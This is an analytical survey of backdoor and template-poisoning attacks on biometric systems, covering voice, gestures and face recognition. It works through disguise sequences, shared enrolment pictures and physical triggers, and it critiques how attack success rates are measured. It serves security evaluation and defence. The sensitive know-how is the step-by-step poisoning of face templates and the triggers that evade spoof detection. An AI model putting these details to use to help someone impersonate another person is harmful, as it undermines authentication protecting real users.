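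In *MASTERKEY*'s playback tests for verification, a loudspeaker played the trigger and an iPhone recorded it from 0.2 to 1 metre away. The trigger mostly matched more than 80% of the 310 targets on four poisoned networks. For telephone calls, the researchers prepared the poisoned audio by adding noise and removing the frequencies that a phone line doesn't carry. In one place the paper reports 80% success over the phone on all six networks, and in another it reports an average of over 60%. All these figures use the threshold of 0.75.

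### Touchscreen gestures

Continuous authentication checks throughout a session whether the person using a phone is still its owner, based on how they type, swipe and hold it. Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues attacked such a system in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), with data from 51 people who typed, read a text, browsed a picture gallery and tapped the screen.

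Lahrech and colleagues trained two kinds of network on triplets, each made up of an anchor sample, another sample from the same person, and a sample from someone else. Training moves the anchor closer to the same person's sample and away from the other person's. To poison the data, they put a trigger on some of the other people's samples and relabelled them as coming from the same person as the anchor. The trigger was a constant high value in four of the measured features during the last five of 50 time steps.

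One network was an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step, and the other was a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short local patterns. The table gives the share of impostor samples that each poisoned network accepted:

| Task | LSTM, no trigger | LSTM, trigger | CNN, no trigger | CNN, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 24% | 29% | 27% | 35% |
| Reading | 23% | 31% | 26% | 36% |
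| Gallery | 32% | 25% | 36% | 30% |
| Tapping | 40% | 41% | 40% | 48% |

The ASR was 25% to 48%, but the same networks accepted 23% to 40% of impostors without the trigger. The trigger added at most ten percentage points, and in the gallery task it made acceptance less likely. Lahrech and colleagues conclude that simple, repetitive gestures such as tapping are the most vulnerable. Tapping has the highest ASR, but the networks are also worst at rejecting ordinary impostors on tapping, and the trigger added only one percentage point on the LSTM.

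The poisoning made the networks less accurate overall, raising the FMR by five to nine percentage points and causing them to reject more genuine users. On the typing task, the LSTM's acceptance of genuine samples fell from 84% to 76%. Even the unpoisoned networks accepted 16% to 33% of impostors, so the experiment can't show whether a backdoor would work in a system accurate enough to protect a phone.

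A person also probably could not perform the trigger. The phones' sensors recorded 200 values per second. If each time step is one sensor reading, the trigger lasts 25 milliseconds and requires exact values in four features at once. An attacker would probably have to insert it into the sensor data directly, which requires access to the phone's software.

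## Can an attacker poison the stored template instead of the model?

Yes, and the attacker does not need to change the network. Some systems keep adjusting a person's template after enrolment, so an impostor who gets a few suitable samples accepted can gradually turn it into one that matches both people. An insider can also enrol with a picture or a disguise that other people will match later. Inspecting the training data or the network's weights would reveal neither attack, because the poison is in the stored templates.

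### Templates that change with use

People age, grow beards and buy new glasses, so a template stored at enrolment fits less well over time. *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012) describes two kinds of system that update templates automatically. A self-update system adds new samples that its own matcher accepts. A co-update system uses two traits, such as face and fingerprint, and a match on one can update the template of the other. Nobody confirms whose sample it was, so a wrong match can change the template as well as let someone in.

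Suppose a self-updating system describes each face with two numbers. Ana enrolls with four pictures, at (0.2, 0), (−0.2, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so their average is (0, 0). The system accepts any face within 1 unit of the average and adds it to the template. Ben's face is at (1.5, 0), which is too far away to be accepted.

Ben therefore wears a disguise that puts his face 0.9 from the average, on the side where his own face lies. The system accepts it and the average shifts towards him, so his next disguise can be a little closer to his real face:

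| Accepted disguises | Position of the latest one | New average | Distance from the average to Ben's bare face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | (0, 0) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (0.90, 0) | (0.18, 0) | 1.32 |
| 2 | (1.08, 0) | (0.33, 0) | 1.17 |
| 3 | (1.23, 0) | (0.46, 0) | 1.04 |
| 4 | (1.36, 0) | (0.57, 0) | 0.93 |

After four visits, Ben passes without a disguise. Ana still passes, since her farthest picture is only 0.77 from the new average.

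The number of disguises Ben needs depends on the system. If Ana had enrolled with ten pictures around the same average, each disguise would have moved the average less, and Ben would have needed eight. If the system compared new faces with the nearest stored picture instead of the average, one disguise at (0.9, 0) would have been enough, because Ben's bare face is 0.6 away from it.

### Coloured glasses, one pair per visit

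In *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic simulated a template poisoning attack on three face networks. Their attacker can stand in front of the camera but can't feed images into the system or edit the template directly. The attacker has one photo of the target and doesn't know which pictures the target enrolled with. In the white-box version, the attacker knows the network, the matching rule and the threshold.

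The disguise is a pair of glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame. A program computes a series of patterns that move the attacker's embedding step by step towards the target's. The attacker has to choose a pattern strong enough for the system to accept, without knowing exactly where the limit is. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated the limit by rehearsing the attack on ten other pairs of people. The system accepted about four in five of the samples they chose this way.

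They tested 1,000 random pairs of attacker and target, with ten enrolment pictures per target, and added the glasses to photographs by computer. An attack succeeded if the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The ranges cover the three networks:

| How the system compares a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the template | 1% to 4% | 9% to 20% | 77% to 97% |
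| With the nearest sample in the template | 38% to 61% | 93% to 98% | 95% to 100% |
| With a boundary learned around the template | 6% to 9% | 35% to 54% | 81% to 94% |

Lovisotto and colleagues report that their white-box attacks succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injection attempts. That figure reflects the least successful of their 18 combinations of network and matching rule, which reached 71% at the tenth attempt. Some combinations gave recent samples more weight, which helps a system keep up with a changing face but also helps the attacker. With the average rule, this weighting raised success after three attempts to between 55% and 86%.

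The attack was much weaker when the attacker had to compute the glasses pattern on a different network from the one in the system. The success rate after ten attempts then ranged from 5% to 30% and averaged about 14%. Most failures happened at the start, because the system accepted none of the patterns. These attackers could still test patterns on the target system to judge how strong a pattern to use, so an attacker without that access would probably do worse.

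The thresholds also favoured the attacker. Lovisotto and colleagues set them at the equal error rate, which was between 0.9% and 3.0%, so the systems would have accepted roughly one in 110 to one in 30 strangers. A stricter threshold forces the attacker to take smaller steps. If the toy system with four enrolment pictures accepted faces only within 0.8 and Ben again stayed 0.1 inside the limit, he would need eight disguises instead of four. The average would then be at (0.71, 0), too far from Ana's picture at (−0.2, 0), and the system would sometimes reject her.

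### Visits and lockouts belong in the score

A target who can no longer log in will probably enrol again, which deletes the poisoned template. An attacker who wants lasting access therefore has to keep the target's false non-match rate (FNMR) close to what it was. Ben could spoil his own attack by logging in too often. If he logged in three times with his bare face and Ana didn't log in at all, the average would move to (0.82, 0), and Ana's picture at (−0.2, 0) would fall just outside the limit of 1.

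In an earlier attack by Biggio and colleagues, which Lovisotto and colleagues compare with their own, the target's rejection rate rose above 40% after five poisoned samples and above 90% after ten. The system in that experiment started with only five enrolment pictures and discarded old samples as new ones came in, so poisoned samples eventually replaced the target's own. Lovisotto and colleagues tested systems that never discarded samples, and the target's rejection rate hardly changed. They leave the long-term effects of these design choices to later work.

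The number of attempts matters just as much. On FaceNet with the average rule, the success rate was 1% after one attempt, 9% after three and 77% after ten. Each attempt requires a new pair of glasses and another visit to the device, and repeated rejections can trigger a PIN prompt. A success rate for template poisoning is hard to interpret without the number of attempts, including rejected ones, and the target's FNMR before and after the attack.

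The benign baseline also has to change. It should repeat the trial with the target's original template instead of an unpoisoned network, because this attack does not poison the network.

### A detector that looks at direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a defence. Genuine updates tend to scatter around the template's average, while poisoned ones consistently lie in the attacker's direction. For each new sample, the detector finds the direction from the average to the sample, then computes the cosine of the angle between that direction and the previous one. The cosine is 1 for Ben's disguises, which all lie in the same direction, and 0 for Ana's pictures at (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2).

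The evaluation compared poisoned sequences with more than 1.1 million genuine updates. The detector's equal error rate was 5.4% to 7.9%, depending on the network. At that threshold, it caught more than 99% of attacks by the second injection, when the system still accepted under 6% of the attacker's undisguised pictures. When the genuine updates showed the target in glasses or sunglasses, the equal error rate rose to between 11.3% and 14.6%, because glasses, like poisoning, shift the embedding in a consistent direction.

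For FaceNet, the error rate of 7.7% means that the detector wrongly flags about one genuine update in 13. This usually does little harm because the user still gets in. But the false alarms are concentrated on lasting changes in appearance, such as new glasses, which are the reason for updating templates.

The >99% figure is also for an easier case, in which the attacker's samples arrive one after another. On a real phone, the owner would log in between the attacker's visits, so a detector that compares only neighbouring updates would often compare the attacker's samples with the owner's. An attacker who knew about the detector could also vary the direction of the samples, though this would probably take more visits.

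### What current phones and computers do

Automatic updating is still in use. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, Face ID may keep the new embedding after a successful match if its quality is good enough. It can also add one after a failed match if the face nearly matched and the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. Apple also says Touch ID expands its map of a fingerprint with use.

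Unlike the simulated systems, Face ID discards the added data after a finite number of matches. An attacker would have to finish before the early samples expired and then keep returning to renew the backdoor. Face ID also uses infrared and depth images and a spoof-detection network, so glasses that fool an ordinary camera might have no effect. As of early December 2026, there is no known public demonstration of the attack on Face ID. The passcode route looks easier for a relative who resembles the owner, but anyone who knows the passcode can already unlock the phone.

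Windows Hello lets the user decide when to update the template. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* tells people who have changed their appearance to select "Improve Recognition", which adds another face template. Lovisotto and colleagues note that Windows Hello asks for the PIN or password before an update, so an impostor would also need one of these.

Later research has extended the idea to fingerprints. *Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists an attack called LOPA that reduced the authentication performance of self-updating fingerprint systems by 42.86%. That figure describes the loss of accuracy, which can be large even if an attack doesn't let a chosen impostor in.

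### One stored picture for two people

An attacker with an accomplice can poison the template at enrolment, without waiting for updates. The two make a picture that resembles both of them, and the accomplice enrols it under their own name. Andrews, Tanay and Griffin (2019), in *Multiple-Identity Image Attacks Against Face-based Identity Verification*, explain why this works. In the networks they studied, the embeddings of two strangers are about 90° apart, while those of two pictures of one person are typically 40° to 60° apart. An embedding halfway between two strangers is only about 45° from each, so the system can easily match it to either.

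An attack counted as successful only if new photos of both people matched the stored picture. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, a picture whose embedding is exactly halfway between the two people's embeddings would succeed for about 95% of random pairs photographed from the front in controlled conditions. With varied photos from the web, it would succeed for about 40%, because the embedding of a person's new photo is often far from that of the old one.

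Real pictures fall short of this ideal. Andrews and colleagues blended the two faces directly, and also trained a generator to draw a face from the halfway embedding. The generator was trained against SENet-128. These are the success rates for 10,000 pairs of people in the controlled photos:

| Network in the system | Blend, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Blend, FMR 1 in 10,000 | Generated face, FMR 1 in 1,000 | Generated face, FMR 1 in 10,000 |
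|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-128 | 37.2% | 14.8% | 76.9% | 39.7% |
| SENet-256 | 44.0% | 18.9% | 71.0% | 34.0% |
| LtNet-256 | 66.4% | 42.8% | 54.2% | 21.2% |

The stricter threshold removes a third to almost two thirds of the successes. The attack works more often when the attacker and accomplice are more alike. When Andrews and colleagues kept only the more similar half of the pairs, success with blends on LtNet-256 at 1 in 1,000 rose from about 66% to 77%. They doubt that a human expert would accept any of their pictures as either person, but they are less sure that experts would reject pictures from better generators.

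More people can share a template, but the attack succeeds less often as their number grows. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an insider who enrols wearing a patch that makes the template resemble several accomplices, who later pass with bare faces. With randomly chosen accomplices, a first test succeeded in 9 of 10 cases for one accomplice, 10 of 45 for two, 4 of 120 for three and none of 848 for four or more. At the threshold used, a cosine similarity of 0.24, one template could in theory match 17 people whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. The main limit was evidently how far the small patch on the insider's cheek could change the template. With carefully chosen accomplices, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time for two accomplices when the attackers knew the network, and up to 79% when they didn't.

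### A pattern that others can wear

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* describes the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), in which an insider enrols wearing a printed pattern. Like an all-to-one backdoor, the attack can then be used by any number of accomplices wearing the same pattern. The pattern is most effective around the eyes, an area face networks rely on heavily to tell people apart.

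The researchers designed patterns using one network and tested them on five others, with a similarity threshold of 0.35. Patterns made with high-quality celebrity photos produced matches in 92% to nearly 100% of trials. With three other photo collections, the range was 52% to nearly 100%. Faces without the pattern matched at most 1.5% of the time. Having the insider wear the pattern too mattered. When only the attacker wore one, computed to match the insider's ordinary face, success on the five networks ranged from 0.2% to 85.5%.

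Three commercial face-matching services accepted at least 99.6% of digitally edited pictures, and two others accepted 42.7% and 18.6%. The researchers then printed patterns for five insiders and had five other volunteers wear them, which gave 25 pairs. When enrolment and login both took place in front of a camera, the first three services accepted 24, 24 and 14 pairs, and the other two accepted 8 and 2.

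They also tried three access-control devices with spoof detection, allowing each attacker up to three attempts. The devices accepted 25, 13 and 5 of the 25 pairs. The paper gives the second rate as 42%, but 13 of 25 is 52%. When the attackers added an ordinary face mask, all three devices accepted all 25. The researchers attribute this to the mask hiding the attacker's own remaining features. The main results do not include a control group wearing masks without the pattern, which would show how much of the effect comes from the mask alone.

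FIBA requires someone to enrol with a conspicuous pattern on their face. The researchers surveyed users and found that enrolment was rarely supervised, and some systems let people upload their own picture. They recommend checking for patches and for a live face at enrolment, and asking people to remove masks at login. They also tried to fix the network itself with extra training to separate faces that share a pattern. This reduced the similarity between wearers at first, but the network's ordinary accuracy then declined rapidly.

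## What does an attack success rate count?

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack trials that succeed:

ASR = attack trials that the system accepts / all attack trials

Papers that calculate this fraction differ in what they count as a trial, what they count as acceptance, and which trials or trained models they exclude. Two studies of the same backdoor could therefore report very different rates.

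Suppose an attacker claims to be each of four bank customers and makes three attempts per customer. The similarities to the customers' templates are:

| Customer | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The system accepts 9 of the 12 attempts at a threshold of 0.5, an ASR of 75%, and 4 at a threshold of 0.7, or 33%. If the tester instead counts the customers whom the attacker impersonated at least once, the rates are 100% and 50%. A closed-set classifier might assign all 12 attempts to the claimed customer, because that customer only has to score higher than everyone else on its list.

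### Definitions in the published studies

| What counts as a success | What one trial is | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier gives the picture the target's label | One picture with the trigger | Unnervik and colleagues |
| The similarity passes a fixed threshold, with no stated false match rate (FMR) | One comparison with a template | *MASTERKEY* |
| A sample with the trigger matches the target at a stated FMR (1 minus the false non-match rate, FNMR) | One comparison | Voth and colleagues |
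| Two different people match while both carry the trigger | One pair of pictures | Le Roux and colleagues |
| The system accepts at least one of several attempts | One enrolled person, with the whole series of attempts | *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, Zhai and colleagues |

The classifier definition is common in older work. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), in which Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings as triggers, defines the ASR as the probability that the model gives a poisoned test picture the target's label. *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition* (2022) uses nearly the same definition and reports an ASR of 100% for two models trained on faces from the LFW collection. One of them had only two labels to choose from, so a trigger that merely makes the attacker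 hard to recognise could produce the target's name half the time or more. A high rate there is weaker evidence than it would be with thousands of labels.

ASRs also differ in whether they count attempts that never reach the comparison. If the face detector misses 20 of 100 attempts and 60 of the other 80 match, the ASR is 75% of comparisons but 60% of attempts. Le Roux and colleagues account for such losses with a "survival rate", which is the product of the face detector's average precision, the share of detected faces that pass the spoof detector, and the share of the remaining pairs that match. With made-up values of 90%, 80% and 95%, the survival rate is about 68%.

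This describes a single visit. In an all-to-one attack, the accomplice also has to get through the detector and the spoof check at enrolment. If the chances of passing these checks are independent and the same at both visits, the attack works on the first try only 0.9² × 0.8² × 0.95 = 49% of the time.

### A success rate needs a false match rate beside it

A similarity threshold of 0.5 may be strict on one network and lax on another, and a reader can tell which from the FMR at that threshold. A bank that unknowingly buys a poisoned network will set the threshold using that network's scores on ordinary pictures, so a tester should do the same. The unpoisoned network used for comparison then needs its own threshold, set to give the same FMR.

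In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) studied how much general-purpose image networks reveal about the identity of people in pictures. They chose each threshold on one group of people, aiming for a false match rate (FMR) of about 1 in 10,000 where they had enough comparisons, then kept it fixed when measuring results on different people. This is good practice because adjusting the threshold on the test pictures can make the reported error rates look better than those a user would get.

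The same paper also tests attacks that reconstruct a face from its embedding, but it uses a looser rule for them. A reconstruction counts as a success if it passes the threshold at the equal error rate, which was a cosine similarity of only 0.1051 on an ArcFace network. A reconstruction that passes this threshold might fail at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

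### Several attempts counted as one

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 60% of the time on a single try has a 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% chance of working at least once in three tries. The benign baseline also rises with three tries, from 1% to about 3% in the case of an unpoisoned network with a 1% rate per attempt. Comparing 93.6% with 1% is therefore uneven, because the first rate allows three tries and the second allows only one.

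Real attempts are rarely independent, because some people are harder to match than others. With a single-try rate of 60%, the rate over three tries could be as low as 60%, if the same people always match, or as high as 100%. This also affects the baseline. For one attacker in the master key test, the three photos each matched 1.10% to 1.28% of people on the unpoisoned network. If the matches were independent, at least one of the three photos would match 3.6% of people, but the measured rate was 1.62%. It is therefore better to measure the baseline with the same series of attempts than to calculate it.

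The single-try rate makes it easier to compare attacks, while the rate over several tries is closer to what a bank faces if it allows that many before locking the account. Readers need to know how many attempts either rate covers.

### Strangers with the same number of tries

Many researchers treat the ordinary FMR as the reference point for impersonation. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that, even without poisoning, it is no longer safe to assume that an attacker who knows nothing about the system and sees only "accept" or "reject" for a few attempts can do no better than a random stranger.

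Earlier generated faces had done no better than strangers' faces against newer networks. Paik and colleagues instead assume that the attacker can buy access to the same commercial face-matching service the target system uses. The attacker uses the service's similarity scores for their own pictures to find where people's embeddings crowd together, then generates a set of faces to cover the most crowded regions. Collecting the scores from Amazon's service cost about $100.

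Their impersonation rate is the share of enrolled faces that match at least one of the generated faces. They compare it with the rate for the same number of randomly chosen real faces, and with the number of attempts multiplied by the FMR. That product is an upper limit on the expected rate for random strangers, whether or not the attempts are independent. These are the results on LFW at an FMR of 1 in 10,000:

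| Network | Attempts | Attempts × FMR | Random faces | Generated faces | Generated / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace | 5 | 0.05% | 0.054% | 0.441% | 8.2 |
| ElasticFace | 10 | 0.10% | 0.109% | 0.550% | 5.0 |
| ElasticFace | 30 | 0.30% | 0.325% | 1.685% | 5.2 |
| Amazon | 5 | 0.05% | 0.049% | 0.143% | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 10 | 0.10% | 0.098% | 0.199% | 2.0 |
| Amazon | 30 | 0.30% | 0.294% | 0.817% | 2.8 |

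With 30 attempts on Amazon's service, the generated faces succeeded 0.817% of the time, 2.8 times the rate for random faces. Comparing that 0.817% with the single-attempt false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% would make the attack look 82 times as effective as a stranger's attempt, but most of that difference comes from allowing 30 attempts.

Some of the ratios are based on very few faces. The paper reports a 1.75-fold improvement on Amazon's service for another collection, CASIA-WebFace, at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 and with five attempts. The rates are 0.014% and 0.008% of 10,572 faces, so the difference is less than one face on average. The larger improvements at 1 in 10,000 are better supported.

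This result also raises the success rate a backdoor must exceed to show that poisoning helped. Suppose a universal backdoor in ElasticFace let an attacker pass as 1% of users within 30 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000. That would be about three times the rate for strangers, but Paik and colleagues reached 1.7% without altering the training data, so the poisoning would have gained the attacker nothing.

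### Controls for a one-to-one backdoor

A one-to-one claim has several parts: Ben passes as Ana when he shows the trigger, he doesn't pass as her without it, other people with the trigger don't pass as Ana, Ben doesn't pass as other customers, and the poisoning makes the attack work. A high ASR supports only the first part, so each of the others needs a control.

In every row of this table, Ben with the trigger nearly always passes as Ana on the poisoned network. The controls show which explanation is correct:

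| Explanation | Ben without the trigger, as Ana | Other people with the trigger, as Ana | Ben with the trigger, as other customers | Ben with the trigger, as Ana, on an unpoisoned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one backdoor | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| All-to-one backdoor | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Universal backdoor that anyone with the trigger can use | Low | High | High | Low |
| Ben looks like Ana | High | Low | Low | High |
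| The trigger makes any wearer look like Ana | Low | High | Low | High |
| The poisoned network confuses most people | High | High | High | Low |

The tester should also run all of these trials on the unpoisoned network. If 6% of other people with the trigger match Ana on the poisoned network, the backdoor may have spread beyond Ben. But if the unpoisoned network also matches 6% of them, the poisoning probably isn't responsible.

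Classifier tests can miss one of these failures because a classifier gives each picture a single label. If it labels Ben's picture correctly, it can't also label it as Ana. A verification system compares a picture with one template at a time, so Ben's ordinary picture could match both his own template and Ana's. Unnervik and colleagues measure accuracy on the impostor without the trigger, which is a useful control for a classifier, but a verification test needs to compare Ben's ordinary pictures with Ana's template directly. It also needs to measure the FNMR for Ana and for Ben, to confirm that both can still log in as themselves.

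Four of the rates give a rough estimate of what the poisoning added. Suppose Ben passes as Ana in these shares of trials, with both thresholds set to the same FMR:

| Network | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90% | 4% |
| Unpoisoned | 30% | 1% |

The trigger raises Ben's success rate by 86 percentage points on the poisoned network and by 29 on the unpoisoned one. The 57-point difference is the part of the increase that depends on the poisoning. A paper should report all four rates, because an attack that succeeds 60% of the time and one that always succeeds could both produce a 57-point difference.

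### Why a shared pattern can match without a backdoor

All-to-one attacks need a different control because the accomplice's template also contains the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues tested a mask and found that a large pattern on both faces can make two people match even on an unpoisoned network.

A simple model shows why. Let a share w of each embedding's squared length come from the pattern and the rest from the wearer's face. If the faces have a similarity of s to each other and the pattern's part is at right angles to both, the similarity of the two wearers is

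w + (1 − w)s

If two strangers with s = 0 both wear a small sticker that contributes w = 0.05, their similarity is 0.05. If they both wear a mask with w = 0.6, it is 0.6. On an unpoisoned network with a threshold of 0.35, the mask makes them match but the sticker does not. If only one of them wears the mask, their similarity stays at 0, so the control needs the pattern on both faces, as in the attack, to detect this effect.

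The size of w depends on the network and the pattern. A pattern computed to fool face networks can have a much larger effect than its size suggests, and even ordinary patterns may shift the embeddings of clean networks. To test a defence, Unnervik and colleagues took two clean networks, translated one's embeddings into the other's space, and compared their embeddings of the same picture. They set the limit for disagreement so that 5% of ordinary pictures exceeded it. With the checkerboard on the cheek, 27% to 31% of pictures did, and with the small white square, 13% to 29% did.

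The patterns may not have caused all of this increase, because the ordinary pictures came from a different collection. The same faces without the triggers would have made a better control. At a stricter limit, which produced disagreement on 1% of ordinary pictures, the rates with a trigger were only 0% to 4%.

### Which models are in the average

Suppose a research group trains ten networks with the same poisoning recipe. In eight, the backdoor works in 95% of trials, and in the other two it works in 5%. The average ASR is

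(8 × 95% + 2 × 5%) / 10 = 77%

If the group drops the two failures, the average becomes 95%. That figure correctly describes a working backdoor, but an attacker can't use it to judge how likely the recipe is to produce one.

Researchers set their own cut-offs for a failed attack. *MakeupAttack* (2024), which uses make-up as the trigger, counts an attack as failed if its ASR is below 70%. Unnervik and colleagues required at least 80% for ASR and for their three other measures. A network with an ASR of 75% would pass the first test and fail the second. Because the second test excludes networks with an ASR below 80%, the average ASR of those that pass is always at least 80%, even for the small trigger, which averaged 39% across all networks.

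Researchers can have good reason to select networks, because testing whether a defence detects working backdoors requires backdoors that work. But a later paper is wrong to quote the rate for the selected networks as the success rate of the recipe. Readers can avoid this mistake if the original paper gives the number of networks trained, the cut-off, the number that passed and the average success rate before selection.

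### How many independent trials are there?

A confidence interval shows how much a result might change if someone repeated the experiment. Its width depends on which part they repeat:

| What the tester repeats | What varies | What the interval describes |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures of one impostor and one target | Light, pose, camera | How often this impostor passes as this target on this network |
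| New pairs of people on one network | Faces or voices | How well this backdoor works for other people |
| Training with the same recipe | Random starting values, order of the data, and the pair if it changes | How often the recipe produces a working backdoor |

In the example with ten networks, suppose the group ran 1,000 trials on each. Trials on the same network mostly succeed or fail together, so treating all 10,000 as independent gives an interval that is too narrow, 77% plus or minus 0.8 percentage points. For the recipe, the relevant result is that 8 of 10 networks had a working backdoor, and the 95% interval for that share runs from 49% to 94%. Training more networks would narrow this interval, but running more trials on each would barely change it.

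Papers don't always make clear which kind of variation a figure describes. Unnervik and colleagues label the "± 43.16%" beside their small-trigger ASR as a 68.2% confidence interval, but it must be the standard deviation across networks. There were at least six networks, so if the figure were a confidence interval for the average, the standard deviation would be at least 43.16 × √6 ≈ 106 points, which is impossible for rates between 0% and 100%.

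Comparisons on a single network can also depend on each other. Le Roux and colleagues' benchmark has 2,088,960 pairs of pictures of different people, but they come from only 2,048 pictures of 256 people, so each person appears in 16,320 pairs. If one person's embedding lies in an unusual place, thousands of results change together.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, work out how to allow for this. With G people and the same number of pictures of each, the variance of the measured match rate is

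variance = 2V / (G(G − 1)) + 4(G − 2)C / (G(G − 1))

- V is the variance of the match rate from one pair of people to another.
- C is the covariance between the rates of two pairs that share a person, such as Ana with Ben and Ana with Carl.

If C is zero, the variance shrinks roughly with the square of the number of people. Otherwise the second term soon dominates, and it shrinks only in proportion to the number of people. Suppose the match rate r on the benchmark is 10%, V is 0.02 and C is 0.002. The variance is then about 0.0000317, and the effective number of independent trials is

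r(1 − r) / variance = 0.09 / 0.0000317 ≈ 2,800

So two million comparisons would carry about as much information as 2,800 independent ones. The confidence interval would be 10% plus or minus 1.1 percentage points, rather than the 0.04 points you get by treating every comparison as independent.

Fogliato and colleagues set the minimum effective number at G/2, the number of pairs that G people can form without using anyone twice, or 128 for 256 people. They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that works even near 0% and 100%, with the effective number in place of the raw count. In one simulation, they compared two equally accurate algorithms on 50 people with five pictures each. The naive Wilson interval and two common resampling methods could lead a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse.

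Many attack papers report rates of exactly 100%. Simple resampling fails for these rates because every resampled set also has a rate of 100%, so the interval has no width. For example, the access-control devices accepted all 25 pairs of masked insiders and volunteers. A Wilson interval for 25 independent successes runs from 87% to 100%. But the pairs combine only five insiders with five volunteers, so at most five pairs have no person in common. With an effective sample size of five, the interval runs from 57% to 100%.

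These methods account for variation between people but not between training runs. If a study has only one poisoned network, its test pictures can't show how a second network would turn out, however they are analyzed.

### What the official measures leave out

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the standard for FMR and FNMR, is in its second edition, which was published in 2021 and corrected in September 2024, according to iTeh Standards. It separates single comparisons from whole systems. The table of contents from DIN, the German standards body, lists FMR and FNMR under one-to-one comparison, and the false accept and false reject rates under verification systems. The distinction matters for attacks because a face that the detector misses never produces a comparison.

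An attack success rate for single attempts at a fixed threshold is calculated in the same way as a false match rate (FMR), but on comparisons that the attacker has prepared. According to iTeh Standards, the testing standard doesn't cover deliberate attacks. An ordinary FMR test therefore includes no trigger and gives testers no reason to compare the network with an unpoisoned version.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures attacks on a complete verification system with the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which ID R&D, a biometrics company, describes as the likelihood of a successful attack on the system as a whole. The standard's related measure for identification counts only attacks with the same kind of instrument, such as one type of mask, according to nlfnorm.cz's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), a catalogue entry for the Czech edition. Backdoor studies could likewise report a separate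 success rate for each trigger, so that a high rate for an easy trigger doesn't hide a low rate for a difficult one.

The wording varies even among specialists. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* spells out IAPAR as a "match rate" instead of an "accept rate". Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters ISO standard update coming* notes that people have also used "matched" for what the ISO vocabulary calls "mated", meaning two samples from the same person. In a paper about attacks, "matched pairs" could therefore mean pairs the system accepted or pairs of pictures of one person.

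The 2023 edition covers only attacks at the capture device during presentation (ISO/IEC, 2023). Ben showing his trigger to the camera might fall within that scope, but a doctored image fed in behind the camera would not, and neither would the poisoning itself. Unnervik and colleagues point out that a trigger can be as ordinary as a moustache, which gives a spoof detector no grounds for rejection.

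The 2023 edition also introduced RIAPAR, which adds the false reject rate to IAPAR so that a system can't score well by rejecting everybody. Suppose a laboratory tests a backdoored system with printed photos and masks and finds an IAPAR of 5% and a false reject rate of 3%, for a RIAPAR of 8%. If it tested Ben with his trigger, the IAPAR might be 95% and the RIAPAR 98%, but it would have to know which person and trigger to test.

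## Does the attack survive a camera, a face detector and a spoof check?

An attack can survive all three, but its success depends heavily on the spoof check. In one experiment, a backdoor attack succeeded about 93% of the time with one spoof detector and less than 1% of the time with another. Most published success rates don't account for the spoof check, because the researchers fed their pictures straight into the network under attack.

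### What happens to a trigger on the way

Suppose Ben stands in front of the bank's camera with a patterned sticker on his cheek. Distance, blur and lighting change the sticker's colours and edges before any network processes the picture. If the detector finds his face, cropping removes everything outside it. Alignment then rotates and resizes the rest, including the sticker, so that the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth are in standard positions. If the spoof detector then classifies the picture as a fake, the extractor never receives it.

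Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) tested triggers on complete systems of this kind in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, the first version of their *SoK* survey. The extractor receives a picture of only 112 by 112 pixels, so the whole pattern on a sticker covering 2% of it must fit in about 250 pixels, or a 16 by 16 square.

Fine patterns can be lost before they reach the spoof detector. Le Roux and colleagues tested one trigger, a pattern computed to strongly activate the network, that made poisoned spoof detectors accept every fake when tested alone. In a complete system, the detector accepted 7.0% of fakes with the trigger and 7.9% without it. They suspect that face alignment destroys the pattern.

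### Sunglasses, stickers and earrings

Wenger and colleagues had already tested whether real objects work as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photos of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. They then trained classifiers to name the ten people, starting from networks pretrained on other faces. A quarter of the training photos were poisoned, showing volunteers with the object under the target's name. The attack success rates (ASRs) below are averages over all ten possible targets:

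| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

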